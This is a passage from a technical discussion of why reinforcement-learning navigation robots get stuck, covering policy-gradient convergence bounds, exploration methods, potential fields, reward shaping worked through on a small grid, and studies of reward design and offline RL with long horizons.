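Mei and colleagues' bound contains the constant c, and nothing in their result prevents c from being minute on a long task. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, built a task on which this happens. They gave training every advantage, with exact gradients, equal initial probabilities for all actions, and episodes that start in every state equally often. The number of updates is still at least

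(c₁/η) · |S|^(2^(c₂/(1 − γ)))

where η is the step size, |S| is the number of states, and c₁ and c₂ are fixed positive constants. This many updates are necessary just to bring the average shortfall down to 0.07, on a task where the best policy earns nearly 1 from the states that matter. The discount horizon 1/(1 − γ) appears in an exponent of an exponent. Li and colleagues do not give values for the constants, so the formula does not yield a number of updates for, say, γ = 0.99.

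The task is a chain whose length is proportional to the discount horizon. In each main state, the robot can stop and collect about 0.5 or continue towards a reward of nearly 1 at the end. The best policy always continues. A third action usually stops the robot too, but occasionally makes it jump ahead.

Early in training, continuing is a bad choice for a robot far from the end, because its later choices are still poor and it would probably miss the larger reward. Training therefore lowers the probability of continuing until the robot behaves well two states further along. By then the probability is tiny, and because the update is proportional to it, it recovers very slowly. Meanwhile, the probability of continuing keeps falling in states further from the end.

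Li and colleagues show that the time to learn a state grows at least roughly as the 1.5th power of the time for the state two places nearer the end. If one state takes 1,000 updates and the relation holds exactly, the states two, four and six places further from the end take about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion updates.

Such a plateau is not strictly a local optimum, because a small change in the right direction would still improve the policy. Practitioners may call it one because it looks like one during training: the learning curve is flat, the gain from any small change is too small to measure, and the computing budget runs out. To check whether the network could represent a better policy, researchers can train it on a successful agent's data, as Nachum and colleagues did with their shadow agent.

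The construction is a worst case, and nobody has shown that training goes this badly on navigation tasks. But in both the construction and the detour round the wall, an early choice leads to more reward only once the later choices are good.

### A different update and an entropy bonus

The slow convergence is a property of this particular update. Natural policy gradient rescales the gradient so that rarely visited states and rarely tried actions no longer slow it down. For a softmax table, the update is

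θ(s, a) ← θ(s, a) + η/(1 − γ) · A(s, a)

Agarwal and colleagues prove that natural policy gradient, with a large enough step size, comes within ε of the best value in at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) updates, however many states there are. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1 per step, values can reach 100, and 20,000 updates are enough to come within 1 of the optimum. Li and colleagues note that natural policy gradient underlies PPO, the method used to train many of the navigation policies above.

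The guarantee assumes that the exact advantage of every action is known, including actions the robot has never tried, such as going round the wall. PPO also only approximates the natural gradient, so the guarantee does not carry over to it.

An entropy bonus is another common remedy. It adds a term to the reward, weighted by a number τ, that is larger when the policy is more random, which keeps any action's probability from getting too close to zero. Mei and colleagues proved that with exact gradients, the bonus makes the shortfall shrink exponentially with the number of updates t, whereas without it the shortfall can shrink no faster than 1/t.

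However, training with the bonus converges to a policy that is too random by design. In the example with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, the policy trained with τ = 0.1 takes the best action only 73 per cent of the time. Mei and colleagues suggest reducing the bonus during training or turning it off after a first phase. They also note that the bonus rewards randomness regardless of what the robot has already learned, so it does not solve the exploration problem.

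### Twenty correct choices in a row

For example, a robot might have to choose left or right at each of 20 junctions in a corridor. A wrong choice sends it back to the start, and the only reward comes after the twentieth correct choice. A random policy succeeds with probability (½)²⁰, or about once in a million attempts. Until the first success, every sampled return is zero, so the estimated gradient is exactly zero and the policy does not change.

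Larger training runs help up to a point. If each attempt took one step per junction, Wijmans and colleagues' 2.5 billion steps would allow 125 million attempts at this 20-junction corridor, and about 120 would succeed by luck. With 40 junctions, the chance of even one success in the same number of steps would be about 1 in 18,000.

The method can also fail when the gradients are exact. Agarwal and colleagues analyse a similar chain with four actions per state, where every episode starts at the same end. If the policy takes the correct action less than a quarter of the time in every state, the gradient shrinks exponentially with the chain's length. For a chain of about 600 states, their bound puts the gradient below 10⁻⁷¹, which a computer could easily round to zero. The policy's value is still at least 75 below the best possible.

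But the chain is not hard for every learning method. Agarwal and colleagues point to exploration algorithms such as R-MAX, which need a number of trials that grows only polynomially with the size of the task. R-MAX optimistically assumes that any action it has not tried often enough leads to the highest possible reward, and it plans a route to such actions. In the corridor, one trial of each choice is enough, so a robot using R-MAX makes at most one mistake per junction.

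| Junctions | Random attempts per success | Attempts an optimistic robot needs, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 11 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 21 |
| 30 | about 1.1 billion | 31 |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 41 |

R-MAX is an RL algorithm, so the corridor is not evidence that RL in general cannot learn long sequences. But R-MAX learns a model of the corridor and searches that model for a route, which makes it close to a planner that builds its own map. It also has to recognise each junction when it returns there. This is easy when the states are stored in a table but hard with camera images, because two views of the same place are never quite identical.

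### A true local optimum with two states

The guarantees above require a policy that can change its behaviour in one state without changing it in another. Bhandari and Russo give an example of what can happen otherwise. At each step, their agent is on the left or the right and chooses where to be next. Staying on the left costs 1 per step, staying on the right is free, and each move between them costs 2. The policy has one parameter, θ, which is the probability of choosing right from either place.

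With γ = 0.9 and equally likely starting places, the expected discounted cost is 10.5 + 17.5θ − 27θ². This is 10.5 if the agent always chooses left (θ = 0) and 1 if it always chooses right (θ = 1). But as θ increases from 0, the cost first rises, reaching about 13.3 at θ = 0.32, because an agent that goes right only occasionally incurs a cost for the move and soon another for coming back. If training starts below 0.32, the gradient updates lower θ to 0. Every small change from θ = 0 makes the policy worse, so it is a local optimum in the strict sense, and more training with the same updates will not help.

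With a separate parameter for each place, the agent no longer gets stuck. It first learns to stay on the right when it is already there, and then moving there from the left also increases its reward. With a single parameter, the agent cannot adopt the intermediate policy of staying put. Bhandari and Russo's condition is that the set of available policies must be closed under policy improvement, meaning that it also contains the result of each one-step improvement. Containing the best policy is not enough in general. If the set is almost closed, they can still bound how bad a stopping point can be.

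Partial observation can produce the same local optimum. An agent that cannot tell left from right has to use the same probabilities in both places, so it is limited to this one-parameter policy. If the agent learns to use a memory, it may be able to tell the two places apart, which would remove the local optimum.

### Neural networks and sampled gradients

A neural network also shares parameters between states, so a change that helps at one junction may hurt at another. A large network can often learn to treat the two junctions differently, but no general theorem guarantees that training will achieve this. Bhandari and Russo mention a proof for very wide two-layer networks, which in that setting behave almost like weighted sums of fixed functions. The recurrent and attention-based policies in the navigation experiments are very different from such networks.

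For policies that may not include the best one, Agarwal and colleagues prove weaker guarantees. Their bound for natural policy gradient contains the term

√(D · ε_approx / (1 − γ)³)

where ε_approx is the average squared error that remains after the best possible fit to the values. Take γ = 0.99, D = 10 and an error of 0.0001. Leaving out constant factors, the term is about 32 on a scale where values can reach 100. Real policies may do much better than this, but the theorem does not promise it.

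Sampling adds noise, and a lucky run of rewards can make a mediocre action dominant before the policy has tried the best one often enough. Starting with equal probabilities protects the best action when gradients are exact, but Mei and colleagues warn that it is not enough when gradients are sampled. A later paper, *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2023), proves that sampled softmax updates still reach the best action when there is only one choice to make. In a long task, the samples may also never include the states that matter.

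### A small robot among obstacles

In *Deep RL for Autonomous Robots*, Andersson and Doherty (2019) tested PPO on a task that looks easy. A simulated robot controls its velocity directly, without inertia, and has to stay near the centre of a 3 m square while avoiding up to three moving obstacles. It loses reward in proportion to its distance from the centre, and loses much more if it collides.

PPO learned quickly when the obstacles stood still and the robot always started in nearly the same place. With moving obstacles and random starts, it needed at least ten times as much experience. After 40 million steps, some runs seemed stuck and others were still improving slowly. Serious collisions continued at 0.1 to 0.2 per minute, and runs of up to 120 million steps with more cautious settings reduced them only a little. Networks trained to imitate a different controller had already behaved safely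 on harder versions of the task, so Andersson and Doherty think safe policies exist here too.

They then placed the robot close to a bad local minimum among a few obstacles. Even with large random variations in its actions, PPO converged to that minimum in four of five runs. Here the local minimum in space is also a local optimum in training, because the reward favours the trapped position and no small change of policy gets the robot out. Five runs is a small sample, and the reward, which is based on straight-line distance, contributed to the result. Still, the test shows why more random variation does little to get a robot around a wall. A detour needs many steps in the same direction, but independent variations at each step mostly cancel out, and the robot's top speed limits the size of each one.

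### Deceptive mazes, novelty search and Go-Explore

A task is deceptive if following the reward leads away from the solution. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, studied this with simulated robots in a hard maze whose dead ends come close to the goal. They trained the robots' neural networks with evolution, which keeps the better networks in a population and randomly alters them, rather than with policy gradients. When they selected the robots that finished nearest the goal, evolution solved the maze in 3 of 40 runs. With novelty search, which selects robots that finish far from where earlier robots finished, it solved the maze in 39 of 40.

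Novelty search ignores the goal and rewards robots for finishing somewhere new, so it stops rewarding a dead end once a few robots have finished there. This works well in a closed maze, where the number of places to finish is limited. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, novelty search rarely found the goal, because the robots could always finish somewhere new outside. In a city, a robot could likewise spend a very long time visiting new streets that lead nowhere useful.

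*First Return, Then Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) presents Go-Explore, an algorithm that keeps an archive of the situations it has reached. It picks one, returns to it without exploring on the way, then tries random actions and adds any new situation to the archive. In the corridor with 20 junctions, a program that always returned to the furthest junction it had reached would need two random tries per junction on average, or about 40 in total.

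Go-Explore averaged more than 43,000 points on the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare and most mistakes are fatal. A typical human player scores about 4,750. The simplest version of Go-Explore returns to an earlier situation by reloading a saved state of the game, which a physical robot can't do. Another version travels back using a goal-conditioned policy, which is trained to reach whatever goal it is given, so a robot using it needs to be reliable over the part of the route it already knows.

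Internal RL, a 2025 method from Kobayashi and colleagues, varies whole subgoals instead of single actions. This produces enough successes to learn from, but the method needs recordings of agents that already pursue such subgoals.

Using mutual learning, Yang and colleagues found a better policy for the same network than PPO alone had found. They did not establish whether the weaker policy was a local optimum or was on a plateau that PPO would eventually have left.

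## How the reward creates or removes local minima

Andersson and Doherty's robot got stuck among obstacles partly because its reward, which depended on straight-line distance, favoured the position where it was stuck. More training helps only if some other behaviour would earn a higher return. If staying there earns the highest possible return, even a perfect learner will stay. If going round the obstacles earns more but the first steps look bad, the best policy does go round, but the learner may have difficulty finding it.

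In this section, "local minimum" means a local minimum in space, not a policy on which training gets stuck.

### Pulls and pushes

Roboticists met this problem before they used RL for navigation. *Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance for Manipulators and Mobile Robots* (Khatib, 1986) treats the goal as attracting the robot and the surfaces of obstacles as repelling it. A controller can add up these forces fast enough to avoid obstacles in real time, without waiting for a planner. The forces correspond to a landscape, called a potential field, in which the obstacles are hills and the goal lies at the bottom of a slope. The robot moves downhill and can get stuck in a local minimum, which is a hollow somewhere other than the goal.

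Koren and Borenstein (1991), in *Potential Field Methods and Their Inherent Limitations for Mobile Robot Navigation*, describe a potential field method for a 125 kg robot. Its computer divides the floor into cells of 10 by 10 cm and stores a value for the certainty that each cell contains an obstacle. Every occupied cell within a 3.3 m square around the robot pushes it away with a force that falls with the square of the distance. The target pulls the robot with a constant force, and the robot steers in the direction of the sum of these forces.

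Suppose the goal pulls the robot with strength 1 and a wall straight ahead pushes it back with strength 0.25/d² at a distance of d metres. The push is 0.25 at 1 m and rises to 1 at 0.5 m, where it cancels the pull. If the robot drifts sideways, the pull draws it back towards the line to the goal, and inside a U-shaped obstacle the side walls also push it back.

Koren and Borenstein tried recovery rules for such traps but found that the rules were likely to produce inefficient routes. Instead, they had the local controller call a global planner when it detected a trap. The robot could also turn away from a doorway it would fit through, because the repulsive forces from the two door posts add up to a force that points straight back from the opening. Koren and Borenstein eventually abandoned potential fields, partly because the robot also oscillated near walls and in narrow corridors.

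### Landscapes with one low point

The local minima appear because the controller adds up attractive and repulsive forces without regard to where the free space leads. In *Exact Robot Navigation in Geometrically Complicated but Topologically Simple Spaces*, Rimon and Koditschek avoid them by constructing navigation functions, which they define as potentials without false minima. The optimal cost-to-go on a grid is also a navigation function, but theirs are smooth, so a motor controller can follow the slope directly.

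LaValle (2020), in *Navigation function in the sense of Rimon-Koditschek*, lists four requirements for a navigation function. It must be smooth, its only local minimum in the free space connected to the goal must be the goal itself, and it must have the same maximum value along every obstacle boundary. It must also have no flat regions, and every point where its slope is zero must be identifiable from the curvature as a minimum, maximum or saddle point.

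Saddles are unavoidable once there is an obstacle to go round. If a round pillar stands directly between the robot and the goal, the left and right routes are equally good, and a smooth landscape must be level somewhere on the dividing line on the robot's side of the pillar. A robot that starts exactly on that line may come to rest there, but the slightest disturbance sends it down one side. For this reason, Rimon and Koditschek's *Exact Robot Navigation Using Artificial Potential Functions* (1992) guarantees arrival only from almost all starting positions.

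They first give a formula for the landscape in a disc-shaped room with disc-shaped obstacles, then stretch the room, and the landscape with it, into the shape of the real one. *Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance Using Harmonic Potential Functions* instead removes false minima by using harmonic functions. The value of a harmonic function at any point is the average of its values on a small circle around that point, so no point in free space can be lower than everything around it.

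Both methods need to know the free space in advance. LaValle adds that the construction becomes hard to apply in complicated, high-dimensional spaces, such as the possible positions of a robot arm, because the program has no explicit description of the obstacles. The methods remove local minima only by building the whole map into the landscape. Reward design in RL involves the same trade-off between removing local minima and needing prior knowledge of the environment.

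### A robot in a pocket

A small grid makes it possible to calculate the effect of different rewards exactly. In this map, R is the robot at (1, 0), G is the goal at (4, 0), and # marks a wall:

```
y =  3   .  .  .  .  .  .
y =  2   .  #  #  #  .  .
y =  1   .  .  .  #  .  .
y =  0   .  .  R  #  .  G
y = -1   .  .  .  #  .  .
y = -2   .  #  #  #  .  .
y = -3   .  .  .  .  .  .
    x = -1  0  1  2  3  4
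```

The robot can move one cell left, right, up or down. If it bumps into a wall, it stays where it is. The shortest path takes 13 steps and leads left out of the pocket, round the top or bottom, and back to the goal.

Suppose that after every step, the designer penalizes the robot by its remaining city-block distance to the goal, which is the number of horizontal and vertical moves it would need if there were no walls. This distance stands in for straight-line distance on a real floor. The robot starts at a distance of 3, and every other cell in the pocket is further from the goal.

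If the robot keeps driving into the wall, it pays 3 at every step. With γ = 0.9, the total is 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. On the way round, the remaining distance is 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and finally 0, so the total is

4 + 0.9 × 5 + 0.9² × 6 + 0.9³ × 7 + … = 37.3

Waiting earns a higher return than going to the goal, so the policy that maximises return never reaches it. Better exploration, a larger network or longer training would only make the robot wait more reliably, because the objective itself is wrong.

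With γ = 0.95, the total discounted penalty is 60 for waiting and 46.3 for the detour, so the best policy is now to take the detour. This policy is hard to learn because the first step out of the pocket incurs a penalty of 4, compared with 3 for waiting, and a robot that comes straight back has gained nothing. When a robot completes the detour after 13 steps, it has accumulated a penalty of 46.3, while a waiting robot has accumulated only 29.2. The waiting robot's total doesn't exceed 46.3 until the 29th step. If training episodes end before then, waiting again scores better than the detour.

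On this map, going round becomes better than waiting when γ rises above about 0.93, but this threshold depends on the size of the pocket. If the top and bottom walls are at y = 5 and y = −5, the detour takes 19 steps and has a return of −80.2 at γ = 0.95. Waiting has a return of −60, so it is the best policy again. For any γ below 1, a wide enough pocket makes waiting the best policy.

A bonus for reaching the goal has the same weakness. On the original map with γ = 0.9, any bonus above about 26 makes the detour worthwhile, but a wider pocket needs a larger bonus. A robot whose bonus was tuned on small maps may therefore reach the goal in training but wait behind longer walls elsewhere. An observer could easily mistake this for a failure of RL to plan.

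### Extra rewards that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to add guidance without changing which policy is best. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a number for every state that expresses how promising it looks. For a move from state s to state s′, the robot then receives an extra reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the task's own reward. Over T steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

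[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because each intermediate potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus. If the potential is zero at the goal, the first term on the right disappears when the robot arrives. It also shrinks to nothing if the robot never arrives and the episode goes on long enough. What remains is −Φ(s₀), which depends on where the robot started and not on what it did. Every Q(s, a) therefore changes by the same amount, −Φ(s), for all actions in a state, and the ranking of the actions does not change.

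In the grid, let the task's own reward be 1 for reaching the goal, with γ = 0.9 and a potential of minus the city-block distance to the goal. The robot starts at a potential of −3, so waiting and taking the detour both earn a discounted total of 3 from shaping. A waiting robot receives this as 0.9 × (−3) + 3 = 0.3 per step. Only the detour also earns the goal reward, which arrives on the 13th step and adds 0.9¹², or about 0.28, after discounting. The detour therefore earns 3.28 and waiting earns 3. The shaping uses the same misleading distance as before, but going round is now the best policy for any size of pocket.

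*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows that, without further knowledge of the task, an extra reward that does not have this form may make a worse policy optimal. Such a reward may still be harmless on a particular map. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result by characterising all the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies.

The best-known example of a harmful extra reward comes from Randløv and Alstrøm's 1998 bicycle simulation. They rewarded the learner for progress towards a target but did not penalise it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles near the start, because part of each circle earned the progress reward. Ng and colleagues trace "bugs" like this one to extra rewards that are not derived from a potential function.

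The same mistake has the same effect in the grid. Suppose the robot gets 1 for each step that brings it closer to the goal, 0 for each step away, and 1 for reaching the goal. If it shuttles between its starting cell and the cell to the left, it earns 1 on every second step, for a discounted total of 4.74, while the detour earns 3.65. With a potential, each step back would subtract what the step forward had added, apart from the discounting in the formula.

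### Why the first step still looks bad

Shaping of this kind leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but it does not guarantee that the robot will find that policy. The first step out of the pocket earns 0.9 × (−4) + 3 = −0.6, compared with 0.3 for driving into the wall. The next four steps of the detour also earn negative rewards. After n steps, the robot's total from shaping is 3 − 0.9ⁿd, where d is its current distance from the goal, so the detour earns no more than driving into the wall until the robot is closer to the goal than it was at the start, which happens at step 11.

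With a time limit, this delay can make the objective wrong. If episodes end after five steps, a robot on the detour is at distance 8 from the goal and has a total of −1.7, while one that waited has 1.2. The difference comes from the term γᵀΦ(s_T), which has not had time to shrink. Setting the potential to zero at the cut-off fixes this, because both robots then have a total of 3.

Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with these shaping rewards makes the same updates as one without them that starts with the potential as its initial Q-values. The potential therefore acts as a first guess at each state's value, which experience later corrects.

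The guess is poor in the pocket. A Q-learning robot would begin by valuing the starting cell at −3 and the cell to its left at −4. The true values are above zero, so the guess is also pessimistic. When the robot drives into the wall, its estimate for that action rises from −3 towards −2.7. The action then looks better than the untried ones, so a robot that always takes the best-looking action will keep driving into the wall.

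Adding 10 to every initial value except the goal's reverses this. The start now has a value of 7 and the furthest cells on the detour have a value of 2, when the true values are at most 1. In the starting cell, every action at first turns out worse than expected. Some moves elsewhere, such as the step back from the cell on the left, raise an estimate for a while. But the pocket contains no reward, so the estimates for actions that the robot keeps repeating there fall towards zero, and the actions it has not tried then have higher estimates. The robot leaves the pocket for the same reason that R-MAX explores a corridor. The best policy has not changed, and the initial values still use the misleading distance. The robot escapes because the added constant, which a designer might well regard as irrelevant, makes those values optimistic.

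### Measuring the distance along the route

The distance measure makes the signal misleading. If the potential is instead minus the geodesic distance, the starting cell has a potential of −13 and the cell to its left −12, so leaving the pocket brings an immediate gain.

The table compares this reward with the others, using γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 for reaching the goal in every row. "Plain progress" rewards the robot for the reduction in distance but leaves the factor γ out of the formula.

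| Added reward | First step: wait | First step: leave | Total: wait | Total: detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Shaping, city-block distance | 0.3 | −0.6 | 3 | 3.28 |
| Plain progress, city-block distance | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.45 |
| Shaping, geodesic distance | 1.3 | 2.2 | 13 | 13.28 |
| Plain progress, geodesic distance | 0 | 1 | 0 | 7.74 |

With city-block distance, leaving out γ makes waiting the best policy again. The robot loses reward immediately when it moves away from the goal and regains the same amount later, when discounting has reduced its value. Plain progress equals proper shaping minus a penalty of 1 − γ times the remaining distance at every step. This penalty is a smaller version of the first reward in the grid example. With geodesic distance, leaving out γ does no harm here, because every step of the shortest route earns 1 and no step can earn more.

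Wijmans and colleagues trained their DD-PPO policies with a reward for plain progress, measured by geodesic distance, and Partsey and colleagues used the same reward. At each step, the robot receives the reduction in geodesic distance minus 0.01, and it receives 2.5 for stopping at the goal. In later training, Partsey and colleagues multiplied the 2.5 by a measure of how direct the route was.

The simulator needs a complete model of the building to calculate the geodesic distance, so a shortest-path search has moved from the robot into its training. At every training step, a search program supplied the information that distinguished good detours from bad ones. The policies therefore did not learn from the goal signal alone that they had to move away from the goal, which weakens one conclusion that supporters of a single policy might draw.

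But the robot has no such search at test time because, as Partsey and colleagues point out, the reward is not available then. They tested the policy in buildings it had not trained in. They also wrote a program that had the map of these buildings and repeatedly chose the short sequence of moves that most reduced the geodesic distance. With noisy movements, this program had a path-weighted score of 84 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for the learned policy, which had its exact position but no map. The policy had evidently learned something about getting round obstacles that applied to new buildings.

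These policies needed a planner during training but not during navigation. For a robot that has to work where no map exists, navigating without a planner matters more than training without one, provided that the training buildings resemble the real ones.

### Paying only at the end

Without a map, a designer can still avoid the misleading distance by giving no reward along the way. In the grid, a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing elsewhere makes the detour worth 0.28 and waiting worth 0. Stepping out of the pocket carries no penalty, so the pocket is not a trap, but the robot also gets no guidance toward the goal. Of the 4¹³ possible sequences of 13 moves, 24 are shortest routes, so a robot that moves at random has about one chance in 2.8 million of reaching the goal in 13 steps. Longer episodes improve the odds because the robot can also take less direct routes.

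Yang and colleagues chose a compromise for their navigation policies. Their episodes last up to 60 seconds, and the robot receives its main reward only during the last two. The reward is

1 / (1 + distance/σ)

where the distance is the straight line to the goal and σ is a constant. They wanted the robot to explore without intermediate rewards to distract it. Since a robot with this reward might learn to put off its arrival until the final seconds, they also check its position at random moments with a small probability and pay the same reward then.

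This reward is sparse in time but not in space. With σ = 1 and cells 1 m wide, a robot that ends its episode in the pocket receives 0.25, one that ends at the outer corner of the detour receives about 0.15, and one that ends at the goal receives 1. An unfinished detour still scores worse than waiting, so some of the trap remains, but it is much weaker than under a penalty at every step because the robot can move away and come back during the episode while losing almost no reward. Yang and colleagues combine a small σ, which rewards precise arrival, with a large one, which gives some reward for getting near and makes training more stable.

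Other designers keep a dense reward and add terms that discourage the robot from getting stuck. Gu and colleagues describe methods that reward the robot for reaching intermediate targets or exploring new places, or penalise it for returning to places it has visited. In the grid with the distance penalty and γ = 0.9, a further penalty of 1 for entering or staying in a cell already visited raises the total discounted penalty for remaining in the pocket from 30 to 40. The detour is then the better choice, with a total of 37.3.

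A penalty of 0.7 would have been too small, and a wider pocket would need a penalty larger than 1. Gu and colleagues object to having to balance several terms and suspect that the result may not carry over to new environments. The penalty also depends on where the robot has been, so a policy without memory cannot determine when it applies. Their own program works with a sparse reward, but it has only six scoring weights and a few thresholds to optimise, and they had already written the rules for getting round an obstacle. Learning those rules from the same reward is a much harder search for a neural network.

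### How experts get rewards wrong

The pocket is easy to analyse because one can calculate the best policy for every reward, but designers seldom do this. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 RL practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, and 92 per cent said they had designed their most recent reward by trial and error.

Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people with RL experience, mostly doctoral students, design a reward for a small game. The game takes place on a grid of 4 by 4 or 6 by 6 cells, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at every step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty. The aim is to spend as many of 200 steps as possible without hunger. Participants had an hour to choose the learning algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not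 and thirsty or not.

The researchers calculated the best policy for each submitted reward and checked whether it did as well as the best policy for the true aim. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83 per cent of the rewards passed this test, but only 47 per cent did when they were in opposite corners. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and 1 for being neither. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink for ever, because the agent collects 0.3 at every step and avoids the risk of becoming thirsty on the way to the food.

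This is the same failure as the robot in the pocket, and it also depends on distance. Another participant's reward worked with neighbouring corners and failed with opposite ones, just as the distance penalty at γ = 0.95 worked for the narrow pocket and failed for the wide one. A designer who tested only the easy layout would have concluded that the reward was correct.

Booth and colleagues identified the cause from what participants said as they worked. Of the participants, 83 per cent ranked the four situations from worst to best and assigned rewards in that order. Only about 30 per cent mentioned that the agent adds up rewards over time, so a small positive reward it can collect indefinitely may beat a large one it must travel to reach. Nearly all of them added guidance to the reward, although every algorithm on offer could learn from a reward that expressed only the aim.

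How well a reward worked also depended on the algorithm and the discount factor. Twenty-two participants tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easy layout. Fifteen of them had dropped an earlier reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well Q-learning did with them. The rankings for γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 had a correlation of only 0.07. One reward produced more than four times as many steps without hunger at γ = 0.8 as at γ = 0.99, so a longer discount horizon, which helped in the pocket, does not always help.

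These results come from one small game, and a research group would spend more than an hour on a reward. However, real navigation rewards have more terms, and the best policy is harder to calculate for a building and a camera than for a grid of 16 cells. The results are a reason to be cautious when comparing methods. If researchers adjust the reward until their own method works and then train a rival method with it, the reward may cause some of the rival's deficit. Similarly, a robot that waits at a wall is weak evidence about RL until someone has checked, at least on a simplified map, that waiting is not the best policy under its reward and discount factor.

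### Letting a program search for the reward

A program can do the trial and error more systematically. Francis and colleagues used AutoRL, which separates the true objective, such as whether the robot reached its goal, from the dense reward the policy trains on. The dense reward is a sum of terms with adjustable weights. AutoRL trains many policies with different weights, scores each by the true objective, and keeps the best. It then searches for a good network design.

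The separation catches the worst mistakes. In the grid with γ = 0.9, a search over the size of the goal bonus would reject every bonus below 26, because the resulting policies never reach the goal. The policy that AutoRL produced for PRM-RL also did far better on sparse roadmaps than the earlier hand-tuned one. It is unclear how much of this gain came from the reward, since the search also changed the network.

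However, the search tests reward weights only on the training maps. Weights that work on a 23 by 18 m floor may fail on a map with a longer wall. If no candidate reaches the goal, all of them score zero and the search cannot rank them. Booth and colleagues also object that AutoRL methods usually fix the reward before optimising the rest of the system, even though the best reward for one network or algorithm may be poor for another. They suggest that optimising the reward and the rest of the system together may work better.

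Language models can propose the terms of the reward as well as their weights. In *Eureka* (2023), Ma, Liang and colleagues gave GPT-4 the code of a simulated task and a description of the goal. GPT-4 wrote several reward functions, the researchers trained a policy with each, and GPT-4 used the results to write improved versions. Its rewards beat those of human experts on 83 per cent of 29 tasks.

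Those tasks involved walking and handling objects, where a policy gets useful feedback within seconds, so they provide little evidence about long detours. Like AutoRL, the method selects rewards by the score on the true aim, so it has the same difficulty when every candidate scores zero. A language model could propose geodesic distance as a reward term, since the idea is well known, but calculating it would still require a map of the training building.

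## Whether longer tasks are harder in themselves

Even with a good reward, a robot may do well on short routes and badly on long ones. Long routes usually differ from short ones in more than length. The robot has to find a longer series of good actions by trial and error and remember more of what it has seen. A reward tuned on short routes may also fail at a wider obstacle. To find out whether length itself is a problem, researchers have to remove these other difficulties.

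Offline RL helps isolate the effect of task length. If the recorded experience covers every relevant situation and the agent observes the full state, a failure cannot be due to exploration or memory.

Spatial local minima and dead ends under partial observation play almost no part in these experiments. Some training runs stopped improving, but nobody has established whether they had reached a local optimum.

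### A billion recorded steps

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test on four simulated tasks. In one, a humanoid robot walks through a large maze. In another, a robot arm moves eight cubes to given positions. The other two are versions of the puzzle Lights Out with 20 and 24 buttons, where pressing a button also switches its neighbours.

The recordings show scripted behavior: walking to random places, moving random cubes or pressing random buttons. The agent has to learn from these recordings how to reach any goal it may receive later. The largest datasets contain a billion steps, about 1,000 times the usual size.

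Park and colleagues removed other difficulties as far as they could. The agent receives the exact state and not camera images, and they dropped test goals that might need behaviour unlike anything in the recordings. They also checked that standard methods generally worked with two cubes or 16 buttons, using data from the same script. They tested four such methods:

- flow behavioural cloning (flow BC), which imitates the recorded actions and learns no values;
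- implicit Q-learning (IQL), which learns values by temporal-difference learning, using only recorded actions;
- SAC+BC, which also uses temporal-difference learning and trains a policy to choose highly valued actions without straying far from the recorded ones;
- contrastive RL (CRL), which learns to tell states that came later in the same recording from randomly chosen ones.

None of them solved all four tasks, even with a billion steps of data, and all of them scored zero on the cubes. On the puzzles, the three methods that learn values succeeded 12 to 19 per cent of the time, almost entirely on one of the five test goals. CRL did best on the maze, reaching 62 per cent success a fifth of the way through training, although its runs varied widely.

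Larger networks did not solve the problem either. Park and colleagues trained SAC+BC with up to 591 million parameters, 35 times the usual number, which took eight days. This helped on some tasks, but performance often levelled off and sometimes fell. They also tried eight other changes, including transformers, larger batches and five times as much training. None worked across all the tasks, but larger batches and longer training helped on the maze. The maze is the only navigation task of the four, so the negative result is weaker for navigation than for cubes and buttons.

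The harder tasks are longer, but they also have more possible states. Going from 16 to 24 buttons raises the number of on-off patterns from 65,536 to about 16.8 million. An agent might fail because it has to tell so many more states apart, so Park and colleagues needed a simpler test to isolate the effect of length.

### How errors in the values add up

Temporal-difference learning computes each state's target from the estimate for the next state, so an error in that estimate carries over into the target. If there is no discounting and every estimate ends up 0.1 above its target, the value is 0.1 too high one step from the goal, 0.2 too high two steps away, and 50 too high 500 steps away.

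Real errors vary in sign and partly cancel, but Q-learning uses the highest estimate at the next state, which favours overestimates. Discounting limits the accumulated error, in this example to 0.1/(1 − γ), or 10 with γ = 0.99. It also shrinks the differences in value that the robot has to detect between states far from the goal.

The training error doesn't reflect any of this, because it only measures how far each estimate is from its target. In the example, the error stays at 0.1 however long the route is.

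Park and colleagues tested this with a "combination lock" of 256 to 4,096 states in a row. As in the corridor with 20 junctions, a wrong choice sends the agent back to the start, but here the agent gets a reward of -1 for every step until it reaches the end. The correct actions follow no pattern, so the agent has to memorise them all. The data cover every state and action equally, which removes the exploration problem, and the agent always observes which state it is in.

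In a lock with 512 states, the correct action at the start is worth −511 and the wrong one −512, because a mistake there wastes only one step. Near the end, a mistake undoes almost all the agent's progress. The difference in value between the right and wrong actions is therefore smallest at the start, where the accumulated error is likely to be largest.

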